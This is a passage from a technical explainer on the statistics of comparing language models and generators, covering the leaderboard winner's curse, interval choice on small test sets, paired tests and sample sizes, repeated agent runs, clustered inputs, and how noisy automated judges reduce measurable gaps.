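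Ten generators form 45 pairs, and a stricter test can account for that many comparisons. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Šidák procedure, which widens the intervals so that they all contain their true values 95% of the time. In this example, it raises the gap needed for significance from 4.4 to 7.3 points.

The inflation of the top score is called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Xu and colleagues measured the effect on public leaderboards of language models, where many entries compete and the top scores are close.

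Their method simulates drawing new test sets. For SWE-bench Verified, they started from a table with a row for each of the 500 tasks and a column for each of 173 models. (A "model" here is a language model plus the software that lets it act as a coding agent.) They drew 268 rows at random, allowing repeats, ranked all the models again on those tasks, and recorded how much higher the winner scored on them than on the full 500. They repeated this 5,000 times and averaged the differences to estimate how much luck typically adds to a winner's score. They then scaled the average down, because 268 tasks give noisier scores than 500.

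Drawing whole rows keeps the models' results on each task together, so models that tend to fail the same tasks also do so in the new rankings. A full-sized redraw of 500 tasks treats chance differences in the original table as real, so it underestimates how easily close models change places. Drawing fewer tasks reduces this problem. In a simulation with known success rates, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction reduced this error to 0.21 points with smaller draws and to 0.46 with the standard full-sized draws.

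The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified were tied at 79.2% on the leaderboard of February 27, 2026. Xu and colleagues estimated that 0.9 points of this was inflation, for an adjusted score of 78.3%. The inflation is smaller than in the example with ten equal generators, although the test has fewer tasks. One reason is that all the models worked on the same tasks, so an easy set would have raised all their scores together. Another is that the 173 models differ widely in quality, and most had no realistic chance of coming first.

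The ranking was uncertain too. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redrawn rankings, and the third-placed model, which had scored 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. For each model, Xu and colleagues calculated the range covering the middle 80% of its ranks, and they put models into the same tier if their ranges overlapped. The top tier had 13 models, or 29 when the ranges covered 99%.

Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer who claims a new record should lead by more than the estimated inflation. The comparison with 0.9 points is rough because that estimate applies to the leaders of February 2026, and earlier leaders may have had fewer rivals and so less inflation. A rise of half a point may reflect a real improvement, but nobody can tell from scores on 500 tasks alone.

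To check the correction on real data, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves. They used one half to rank the models and estimate the inflation, and the other to score the winner again. This second score is right on average because the tasks behind it weren't used to choose the winner. They did this 200 times for each of 14 benchmarks.

On SWE-bench Verified, the winner scored 1.96 points higher on the first half of the tasks than on the second, and the correction reduced this difference to 0.18 points. Both figures come from rankings on 250 tasks, where luck affects the results more than on the full 500. Across all 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

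The correction worked less well in some cases. On SWE-bench Verified, the second-placed model's score went from 0.66 points too high to 0.72 points too low. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks, the winner's score was 7.83 points too high before the correction and 3.22 points too high after it. The 0.9 points are therefore a reasonable estimate of typical inflation, but not an exact correction for a particular model.

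The method also assumes that tasks are independent, but those in SWE-bench Verified come from just 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a project vary together, the estimated inflation for first place rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points. (The 0.9 is an average over the two tied places.) The top tier, however, shrank from 13 models to 4. With so few projects, this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the independence assumption affects the size of the top tier more than the inflation estimate.

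On the full sets of tasks, the estimated inflation for the 14 benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was above one point for seven. Several models shared the top tier on 12 of the 14. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing the winner's inflation to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks, and reducing it to a tenth of a point would take about 63,000.

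An evaluator who can collect more ratings can use a simpler remedy and choose the winner on one set of inputs, then report its score on another. The selection does not inflate the second score. This method cannot fix other problems that Xu and colleagues list, such as models that have seen the test questions in training or developers who publish only their best results.

### Which intervals to use on small test sets

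The calculations above use the bell curve, which is a good approximation for 1,000 outputs and success rates near 50%. For smaller test sets, the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is often too narrow, especially when the success rate is very high or very low.

In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual 95% intervals did best with 100 questions, when they contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They contained it less often with 30, 10 or 3 questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from redrawing the observed results many times, were also too narrow.

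Two other methods did well at all four sizes. One is the Wilson interval. The usual interval calculates the standard error from the measured rate. Wilson's method instead goes through the possible success rates, calculates the standard error that each would produce, and keeps those that lie within 1.96 of these standard errors from the measured rate. With p̂ for the measured rate and z = 1.96, this gives

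centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² )

The centre of the interval is the rate an evaluator would get after adding about two adequate and two inadequate outputs to the sample. This adjustment moves the centre towards 50% and keeps the interval between 0 and 100%.

| Adequate outputs | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% |
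| 98 of 100 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

The other is the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. If s of n outputs are adequate, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution, which standard software can calculate. For 20 adequate outputs out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%.

Near 50%, the choice of interval hardly matters. With 100 outputs and a true success rate of 50%, the usual interval and the Wilson interval both contain the true rate 94.3% of the time. At a true rate of 95%, the usual interval contains it only 88% of the time and the Wilson interval 97%. So the shortfall that Bowyer and colleagues found comes largely from rates near the extremes, and it matters more when evaluating strong generators.

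*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for agents that operate computers, where evaluators may run each task only a few times. It describes the interval's coverage as close to 95% even for three runs and extreme success rates, which is too optimistic for some cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that coverage was usually within 2.5 points of the target but fell to 89% with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%.

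The same paper recommends the Agresti–Coull interval, which is similar to Wilson's but slightly wider, and whose coverage never fell below 92.5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider still, but its coverage is almost always above 95%. Any of the three is a reasonable choice for a single success rate.

To estimate the gap between two generators with separate samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian method described earlier. The evaluator repeatedly draws a plausible success rate for each generator and subtracts one from the other, then takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. When questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one text, Wilson intervals are also too narrow. In the simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

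Sources disagree on which method to use when both generators answer the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method here too, but Arawjo found that it deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. In Arawjo's simulations with 15 to 100 items, an interval by Bonett and Price, which adjusts the counts slightly before applying the usual formula, had better worst-case coverage and was much faster to compute. None of the bootstrap intervals reached 95% coverage on paired scores of 0 or 1, even with 100 items.

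The number of outputs at which the usual interval becomes safe depends on the data, so Bowyer and colleagues don't name an exact limit. In their paper's title, they warn against using it with fewer than "a few hundred" data points. They suggest using the better intervals for test sets of every size, since these are just as easy to compute and perform no worse on large ones. Arawjo's software evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

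## How much is gained by testing both generators on the same inputs, or several times?

Testing both generators on the same inputs usually halves the number of rated outputs an evaluator needs, and cuts it by three quarters or more if one generator is a lightly compressed version of the other. Collecting several outputs per input reduces the number of inputs needed but raises the number of outputs to rate, so it mainly helps when inputs are scarce and ratings are cheap.

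### Only disagreements count

With independent samples, one generator may get easier inputs than the other by chance. Wang compares this to model A scoring 50% on this year's exam and model B scoring 60% on last year's, which may have been easier. If both models take the same exam, the gap in their scores can't be due to one exam being easier.

In a paired comparison, the measured gap between generators A and B is the number of inputs on which only A succeeds, minus the number on which only B succeeds, divided by the total number of inputs. An input on which both succeed or both fail adds nothing to the difference.

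How much a lead means therefore depends on the disagreement rate. In every row below, the generators answered the same 1,000 inputs, and A gave 500 adequate outputs and B 490:

| Only A adequate | Only B adequate | Disagreement rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 inputs | 245 inputs | 50% | 0.69 |
| 55 | 45 | 10% | 0.37 |
| 30 | 20 | 5% | 0.20 |
| 15 | 5 | 2% | 0.04 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test. If the generators are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin flip. Twenty fair flips split 15 to 5 or more unevenly only 4% of the time, while 500 flips split 255 to 245 or more unevenly 69% of the time.

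In a quick approximate version of the test, the evaluator squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84, which is 1.96². For 15 against 5, the result is 100/20 = 5. For 55 against 45, it is 100/100 = 1.

The test works on very small samples if the gap is large. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a made-up example with 20 tasks, in which a new method succeeds on eight that the old one failed and fails on one that the old one solved. The test uses only these nine tasks, and a split of 8 to 1 has a p-value of 0.04.

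### The number of inputs for a paired comparison

To plan a paired comparison, score each input +1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B succeeds, and 0 if they agree. The average of these scores is the gap. Their squares are 1 for every disagreement and 0 otherwise, so the average square is the disagreement rate d, and the variance is d − gap². Putting this in place of the two separate variances gives

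n = (z_false-positive + z_power)² × (d − gap²) / gap²

where n is the number of inputs, each of which needs one rated output per generator. For success rates of 50% and 49%, a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the requirements are:

| Disagreement rate | Only A adequate / only B adequate | A's share of the disagreements | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.5% / 24.5% | 51% | 39,200 |
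| 25% | 13% / 12% | 52% | 19,600 |
| 10% | 5.5% / 4.5% | 55% | 7,800 |
| 5% | 3% / 2% | 60% | 3,900 |

If the two generators disagree on 50% of inputs, one's success on an input doesn't help predict the other's, and the evaluator needs as many outputs as with independent samples. When disagreements are rarer, a one-point gap makes them more lopsided, so the gap is easier to detect. Similarly, it takes about 200 flips to detect that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but nearly 20,000 if it lands heads 51% of the time.

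The same calculation can be done with the correlation ρ between the two generators' scores, by multiplying the number of outputs needed with independent samples by 1 − ρ. In Kotawala's example, comparing success rates of 65% and 60% would take about 1,470 outputs from each generator with independent samples, and a correlation of 0.30 reduces this to 1,028 shared inputs. Kotawala warns that a common shortcut leaves out one of the two generators' variances and gives only 515.

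Kotawala also tried the formula on three pairs of real models, resampling 1,000 evaluations of the recommended size for each pair. McNemar's test detected the gap in about 80% of them, as planned.

Evaluators seldom know the disagreement rate in advance. A small trial run can give a usable estimate of it, but not of the gap in success rates. If two generators disagree on 20 of 200 inputs, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate is roughly 6% to 14%, so detecting a one-point gap would take between 4,500 and 11,100 inputs.

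Pairing also helps an evaluator who has kept the inputs and ratings for the current generator. The evaluator can run the new generator on the same inputs and then needs only one new rating per input.

### How often generators disagree

Low disagreement rates are realistic when both generators are versions of one model. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with more efficient versions of themselves on 20,000 to 25,000 benchmark questions. Most of these versions used quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits than the 16 used in the originals. The original models had success rates between 33% and 57%.

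| Change to the model | Measured disagreement rate | Inputs needed for a one-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 1.3% | 1,000 |
| Other software or hardware | 2.4% to 2.8% | 1,900 to 2,200 |
| 8-bit quantization | 3.2% to 9.0% | 2,500 to 7,100 |
| 4-bit quantization | 10.6% and 12.6% | 8,300 and 9,900 |
| Some weights removed, then retrained | 21.0% | 16,500 |

The last column applies the formula above to the measured rates. The first two rows are for changes that should not affect quality, and their disagreements come from rounding errors. The table omits a 4-bit version that disagreed with the original on 53% of questions, because Kübler and colleagues suspected a software bug.

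Treating paired results as independent samples can hide a real difference. One 8-bit version of a model scored 0.79 points below the original on 25,282 questions. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the drop was more than four standard errors. With the formula for independent samples, the standard error would have been 0.44 points and the drop would not have been statistically significant.

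Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a drop of only 0.3 points, but the evidence is weaker. They used 20,282 questions with a disagreement rate of 4.2%, for which the smallest detectable gap is 0.4 points. The p-value was 0.025 in a one-sided test for drops. They flagged a model if any of three tests gave a p-value below 5%, which could in principle raise the false-positive rate to 15%.

A paired test requires the result for each input. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, compared four models with their 4-bit versions on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. They hadn't kept the result for each question, so they couldn't run a paired test and had to assume a disagreement rate. With 500 questions, the smallest detectable gap is 4.0 points if that rate is 10%, and 2.8 points if it is 5%.

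Their two larger models lost between 0.4 and 0.8 points on every benchmark. At a 10% disagreement rate, detecting a 0.8-point drop takes about 12,300 questions. All eight results were drops, which is some evidence of a real loss, but weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because each model contributed four of the eight.

The largest change was a 3.2-point drop for one of the smaller models. This lies between the two smallest detectable gaps, so Zhuang and colleagues draw no conclusion about it. But a measured gap can be significant even when it is smaller than the smallest detectable gap. At a 10% disagreement rate, close to what Kübler and colleagues measured for other 4-bit models, any gap above 2.8 points is significant, and a 3.2-point drop would have a p-value of about 0.02. However, this drop was the largest of 16 changes, and if quantization had no effect, the chance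 of at least one p-value that low would be around one in three.

Zhuang and colleagues recommend stating the assumed disagreement rate before a comparison and keeping the results for each question. If the upper end of the interval for the measured rate exceeds the assumed rate, the evaluator should recalculate the smallest detectable gap.

Unrelated models disagree more often. For 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that independent samples needed 1.33 to 5.39 times as many questions as a paired comparison, with a median of 2.15. For 50% against 49%, the median saving reduces the requirement from 39,200 to about 18,200.

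Wang reached nearly the same figure from much more data. Wang's method, called all-pairs comparison, uses many models' question-by-question results on an evaluation to calculate the paired variance for every pair with similar scores. Across more than 100,000 pairs on many evaluations, the variance was usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. For scores near 50%, that is 0.25, which corresponds to a disagreement rate of 25% and means 19,600 inputs are needed. An evaluator who knows nothing else about two language models can plan with this number.

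### Leaving out inputs that never cause disagreement

Since agreements don't affect McNemar's test, an evaluator can save effort by leaving out inputs on which the generators are almost certain to agree. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times, with some randomness in its answers, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The result was the same every time on 5,604 questions.

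Removing such questions almost halved the test set. The smaller set still contained 86% of the questions on which the original model disagreed with a 4-bit version, and 89% of those on which it disagreed with an 8-bit version. The ten trial runs also take work, so this is worthwhile only for a developer who will test many versions of the same model.

The shorter test shows only which version is better. Its inputs are no longer a random sample of the population, so the measured rates don't estimate success rates, and the gap in points is larger than it would be on the full set.

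### Several outputs per input

When one generator succeeds on an input and the other fails, the difference is often due to chance. Suppose two generators each have a 50% chance of success on some input. Half the time, one will succeed and the other will fail, although neither is better. Averaging the scores of several outputs from each generator on the same input reduces this randomness.

Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. It splits the variance of the paired difference into three parts:

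- ω² is the variance, from input to input, of the difference between the two generators' probabilities of success.
- σ_A² is the randomness in A's answers. For an input on which A succeeds with probability x, it is x(1 − x), averaged over all inputs.
- σ_B² is the same for B.

With K outputs per input from each generator, the number of inputs needed is

n = (z_false-positive + z_power)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / gap²

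More outputs shrink the randomness in the answers but leave ω² as it is.

As an example, suppose each generator's probability of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across inputs, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. The variance of each probability is 1/12, so ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12. The randomness in each generator's answers is 1/6. For a one-point gap at 80% power, this gives:

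| Outputs per input from each generator | Inputs needed | Rated outputs per generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,700 | 32,700 |
| 2 | 19,600 | 39,200 |
| 4 | 13,100 | 52,300 |
| 10 | 9,200 | 91,600 |
| No limit | 6,500 | No limit |

Generating ten outputs per input reduces the number of inputs needed by 72% but nearly triples the number of ratings. If each rating takes a person two minutes and new inputs are easy to find, one output per input requires the least work. Repeated outputs make sense when inputs are hard to produce and ratings take almost no effort, as with programming tasks that experts write by hand and software checks automatically.

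Miller's numbers for this example are slightly too high because the paper uses ω² = 1/9, while its stated assumptions give 1/12. In its example with no randomness in the generators' answers, detecting a three-point gap should therefore take 727 questions, not 969. Miller has not published a correction. The formula itself is right, and with ω² = 1/12, going from one to ten outputs per question on a set of 198 questions lowers the smallest detectable gap from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

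### How much of the variance is randomness

Repeated outputs help more when comparing real language models than this example suggests. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more to the variance than differences between inputs. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of inputs was typically less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers.

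The choice of inputs therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the total variance. If the same is true of two generators near 50%, and the total variance is 0.25 as in Wang's rule, then averaging many outputs per input could reduce the number of inputs needed to detect a one-point gap from 19,600 to under 4,000.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model of difficulty. The probability of success on an input follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which is U-shaped, so many inputs are either very easy or very hard. At p = 50%, about 41% of inputs have a probability of success below 10% or above 90%, compared with 20% if the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance from randomness in one generator's answers averages p(1 − p)/2. If the same inputs are hard for both generators, the paired variance is twice that, or p(1 − p).

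This model assumes that ω² is zero. It doesn't explain why the rule also held in many cases where differences between inputs were substantial, so it is better to treat the rule as an observed regularity.

This pattern has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests where models score close to chance, the paired variance is nearer to that of independent samples, because two models' lucky guesses are unrelated. Lowering the sampling temperature makes answers less random, so differences between inputs can account for the larger part of the variance. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, this happened at a temperature of 0.2 but not at 0.8, while the total variance stayed about the same.

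Wang's example of the possible savings is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. Wang gives the gap that just reaches significance, and the last column converts it to 80% power:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap that just reaches significance | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, one output per problem | 6 points | 11 points | 15 points |
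| Independent samples, many outputs | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Same problems, one output | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Same problems, many outputs | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 3 to 6 |

Testing both generators on the same inputs or averaging several outputs per input reduces the standard error by about a third, and doing both reduces it by two thirds or more. Using the same inputs removes the variation in difficulty that affects both generators alike, and averaging then removes most of the remaining variation. If the generators are tested on different inputs, one may get easier inputs by chance, and collecting more outputs per input doesn't correct for that.

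The gain is greater for generators that are nearly the same. Wang compared two training methods, starting from the same model and testing both on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An analysis that treated the two sets of results as independent showed no meaningful difference. A paired analysis put the better method 1.7 standard errors ahead, just short of significance. After averaging over five successive stages of training, the lead was 3.5 standard errors.

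### What averaging can hide

Averaging several outputs for each input gives a more precise estimate of the success rate, which is the right quantity to measure if users will see one output per input. Wang describes two situations in which this average can mislead.

A user might take a majority vote over many outputs for each question. If model A is right 60% of the time on every question and model B 90%, voting brings both close to 100%, and B's 30-point advantage almost disappears.

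In the other, the user can check answers, as with formal proofs, and keep trying until one passes. Suppose A succeeds 10% of the time on every problem, while B always succeeds on half of the problems and never on the rest. B's success rate is 50% and A's is only 10%, but with enough attempts A solves every problem, while B still solves only half.

With enough outputs per input, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant if it is the same on every input. The evaluator still has to decide whether a difference of that size matters.

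If an evaluator estimates ω² by averaging the scores of five outputs per input and taking the variance of those averages, the estimate will include some leftover randomness from the outputs. Adding inputs doesn't reduce this error, because it is the same on each one. In Wang's test with MATH500, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. Subtracting the expected leftover randomness reduced the error to an acceptable level.

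### Repeated runs of coding agents

Randomness is a particular problem for agents, which take many steps to complete a task. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues found differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs of the same agent. They tested three language models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks.

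Small differences early in a run can change its outcome. In one case, two runs of the same agent at temperature zero produced identical text for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run planned to search for a piece of code and looked in a single file, while the other looked through the whole directory. The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

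Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this, and it can change the success rate the evaluator wants to measure. One agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many full runs each agent needs for 80% power. At the median standard deviation between runs, 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gap takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point gap takes 36, or 18,000 task attempts. The standard deviations they observed ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, which puts the number of runs for a one-point gap between 8 and 51.

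These numbers are rough, because ten runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If one agent's ten scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the true value is about 1.0 to 2.7 points, which puts the required number of runs between 17 and nearly 120. Wang recommends calculating the randomness from the results on each task instead, which gives a far more precise estimate from the same runs.

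The agents' results fit Wang's rule well. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. That corresponds to a variance of 0.11 per task, or 0.225 for the difference between two such agents, which is about equal to p(1 − p) for a success rate of 34.4%.

The 36 runs are enough to detect a one-point gap on these 500 tasks, but not necessarily on software tasks in general. For software tasks in general, ω² limits the smallest detectable gap, however many runs are made. If ω² is 1/12, as in the example with evenly spread difficulty, the limit with 500 tasks is 3.6 points. For the two closely related models that Wang compared on the same tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from randomness. In a case like that, the limit is around one point.

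### When inputs are related

All of these calculations assume independent inputs, so they are too optimistic when inputs are related, such as when a test set has several questions about one passage. Miller recommends clustered standard errors here. The ordinary calculation squares each score's difference from the average and adds up the squares. The clustered one also multiplies the differences for every pair of questions about the same passage and adds those products. If the scores for a passage tend to be all above or all below the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

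In Miller's examples, the clustered standard error was up to 3.05 times the ordinary one. At that ratio, an evaluator would need about nine times as many questions of this kind to reach the precision that the ordinary formula gives.

The better remedy is usually to find more sources, such as passages, templates or software projects, rather than more questions from each. For mathematics problems generated from templates, Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 between a model's results on two problems from the same template. At that correlation, ten problems from one template are worth only 1.3 independent problems, and adding more can never raise that above 1.35. Going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%.

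Software tasks from the same project are much less alike. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu estimated a correlation of about 0.04. Even so, forty tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

A test set with few sources can't provide a good estimate of the correlation. When Qiu used only the 100 problems in a test set with ten templates, 95% intervals that allowed for the grouping contained the true score 85% of the time. With 40 tasks from two software projects, they contained it 53% of the time. Taking the correlation from other data and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly raised both figures to at least 93%.

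Earlier results on the same benchmark can provide that data. Qiu used ten randomly chosen public entries on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much drawing tasks from fewer projects would raise the standard deviation for 119 other entries. The prediction was within 3% of the median for every design with at least two projects, and using three entries instead of ten was nearly as accurate. The effect varied between entries, so the prediction is a guide to a typical system.

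Qiu's figures are for the score of a single model. In a paired comparison, a passage that is equally hard for both generators affects both scores equally and doesn't change the gap between them. Grouping then matters only if the differences between the generators are correlated within groups, which they can be. When Kotawala grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro by subject, a test set that had seemed large enough turned out to be less than a third of the size needed for two of nine pairs of models.

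Even a weak correlation within groups of related inputs can cancel nearly all the benefit of pairing. Suppose two generators disagree on 25% of inputs, the inputs come in groups of 20, and the differences between the generators' results have a correlation of 0.05 within each group. Detecting a one-point gap then takes about 38,200 inputs instead of 19,600, nearly as many as each generator would need with independent samples of unrelated inputs.

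## What happens when the ratings or the test conditions are imperfect?

Mistakes in the ratings shrink the measured gap, so detecting it takes more ratings. With an automated judge that is right 70% of the time, telling 50% from 49% takes about 245,000 ratings per generator instead of 39,200. Mistakes that favour one generator are worse, because they can create or hide a one-point gap however many outputs the judge rates. Unequal test conditions, such as different amounts of memory, can also create or hide a gap in this way.

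### How a judge's mistakes shrink the gap

Von Däniken and colleagues describe a judge by two accuracies. Write a₁ for the probability that the judge passes an adequate output, and a₀ for the probability that it rejects an inadequate one. A generator with success rate p then gets this share of its outputs passed:

pass rate = a₁ × p + (1 − a₀) × (1 − p) = (1 − a₀) + (a₁ + a₀ − 1) × p

If the judge has the same two accuracies for both generators, the term 1 − a₀ cancels when the evaluator subtracts one pass rate from the other, which leaves

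visible gap = (a₁ + a₀ − 1) × true gap

A judge that is right 70% of the time on both adequate and inadequate outputs shrinks the average gap between the generators from ten outputs per 1,000 to four. If the first generator produces 500 adequate and 500 inadequate outputs, the judge passes 350 and 150 of them on average, or 500 in total. If the second produces 490 adequate and 510 inadequate outputs, the judge passes 343 and 153 on average, or 496 in total.

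The pass rates are still close to 50%, so they are as noisy as before, and a gap 0.4 times as large needs 6.25 times as many ratings. These are the requirements for telling 50% from 49% with 80% power:

| Judge's accuracy on both kinds of output | Visible gap | Ratings per generator |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 point | 39,200 |
| 95% | 0.9 points | 48,400 |
| 90% | 0.8 points | 61,300 |
| 85% | 0.7 points | 80,100 |
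| 70% | 0.4 points | 245,000 |
| 60% | 0.2 points | 981,000 |
| 52% | 0.04 points | 24.5 million |

An evaluator who knows both accuracies can estimate the success rate from the pass rate by subtracting 1 − a₀ and dividing by a₁ + a₀ − 1. If the 70% judge passes 52% of outputs, the estimated success rate is (0.52 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 55%. This correction removes the distortion but doesn't restore the lost precision, because the division enlarges the random error by the same factor as the gap between generators. A thousand ratings from this judge give a standard error of 4.0 points, about the same as 160 error-free ratings.

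Rating mistakes also reduce the benefit of a paired comparison. Two generators that disagree on 10% of inputs need 7,800 shared inputs if the ratings are perfect. If a judge is right 85% of the time and makes independent mistakes on the two outputs, its ratings will differ on about 30% of inputs, mostly because of its own errors. The comparison then needs 48,700 inputs. With a judge that is right 70% of the time, it needs 214,000, hardly fewer than with separate samples. The loss is smaller when the two outputs are nearly identical, because the judge will tend to make the same mistake on both.

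### Mixing human and automated ratings

Von Däniken and colleagues call an evaluation that uses only automated ratings the error-prone case. In their mixed case, the evaluator also has a smaller number of human ratings, which they treat as error-free. The human ratings give an initial distribution of plausible success rates, which the automated ratings then narrow.

When success rates are near 50% and the judge's accuracies on successes (a₁) and failures (a₀) are known exactly, an automated rating provides (a₁ + a₀ − 1)² as much information as a human rating. For a judge that is 70% accurate on both, that fraction is 0.16, so about six automated ratings replace one human rating. Von Däniken and colleagues calculate that a two-point gap just reaches significance when each system has either 5,000 human ratings or 2,500 human and 10,000 automated ratings.

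With a 70% judge, no combination in their main table reaches one point. The best, with 5,000 human and 50,000 automated ratings per system, reaches 1.2 points and would have about a 36% chance of telling 50% from 49%.

Even this is optimistic, because evaluators have to estimate a judge's accuracies by comparing its ratings with human ones. In an appendix, von Däniken and colleagues repeat the calculation with accuracies estimated from the same human ratings. The table shows the smallest gap, in points, that reaches significance. The last three columns each add 50,000 automated ratings per system.

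| Human ratings per system | Human ratings only | 70% judge, accuracies known | 70% judge, accuracies estimated | 90% judge, accuracies estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.4 | 1.5 | 12.3 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 2,500 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

When the evaluator has to estimate the accuracies, the 70% judge adds almost nothing. Doubling the automated ratings to 100,000 hardly changes the last two columns. Without human ratings, even 100,000 automated ones leave a gap of 73 points undetectable. A 90% judge can bring the detectable gap down to 0.9 points, but only with 10,000 human ratings per system in addition to 50,000 automated ones.

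This is because more automated ratings improve the estimate of the pass rate, but not the estimates of the judge's accuracies. With 100 human ratings and a success rate of 50%, the estimate of a₁ is based on about 50 adequate outputs. If the judge is 70% accurate, that estimate has a standard error of 6.5 points, which carries over into the corrected success rate.

A formula that Arawjo uses for a related method gives the size of this floor. If people rate n of the N outputs that the judge rates, their ratings are worth as much as

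n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

human ratings alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones. The formula also reproduces the estimated columns of the table above. Near a 50% success rate, a judge with equal accuracies has r = a₁ + a₀ − 1. With unlimited automated ratings, telling 50% from 49% would still take about 33,000 human ratings per generator with a 70% judge, 20,000 with an 85% judge, 7,500 with a 95% judge and 1,600 with a 99% judge.

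This floor would disappear if the judge were equally accurate on both generators. The visible gap would then have the same sign as the true gap, so the evaluator could tell which generator was better without knowing the accuracies. But von Däniken and colleagues found that most trained metrics performed differently on different translation systems, so they estimated the accuracies separately for each system.

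### Two real evaluations

Von Däniken and colleagues tried their method on data from WMT21, a 2021 machine-translation competition, and Spot the Bot, an evaluation of chatbots. The automated metrics in both give scores on a continuous scale. The researchers converted these scores to pass or fail using the threshold that made the two accuracies as close to equal as possible.

The translation data covered seven English-to-German systems with 527 expert ratings each. The best system had a measured rate of 67% and the next 64%, a gap of about 2.4 points before rounding. The probability that the first was really better was 80%, below the 97.5% required for significance. With 527 ratings per system, a gap had to be about 5.7 points to be significant, and only three of the 21 pairs differed significantly. If the true gap between the top two is 2.4 points, detecting it with 80% power would take about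 6,000 human ratings per system.

Automated ratings helped little. BLEURT, a metric trained to predict human ratings, was right about 60% of the time, and SacreBLEU, a standard version of BLEU, about 52%. Adding 1,000 ratings from either metric to the 527 human ratings lowered the threshold for significance only to 5.6 points.

Von Däniken and colleagues also tried a smaller design with 100 human ratings per system, which gave a threshold of about 13 points. Using BLEURT lowered the threshold to 11.2 points, but no pair of systems was distinguishable in either case. They calculate that even a billion SacreBLEU ratings would not have helped, because 527 human ratings leave too much uncertainty about the metric's accuracy.

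Spot the Bot had about 600 human ratings for each of six chatbots. Of the 15 pairs of chatbots, 14 differed significantly, including every pair among the top three, whose measured rates were 38%, 30% and 24%. The gaps were larger than in the translation data.

With 100 human ratings per chatbot, 11 of the 15 pairs still differed significantly. Adding 10,000 automated ratings per chatbot from USR, a metric for dialogue, did not change that number. For the two best chatbots, it raised the probability that the leader was really better from 88.2% to 88.9%.

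Better calibration also makes smaller gaps detectable. With 10,000 ratings from a judge that is 60% accurate, the smallest significant gap was 11 percentage points when its accuracy was estimated from 600 human ratings, and 8 points with 5,000.

### Mistakes that favour one generator

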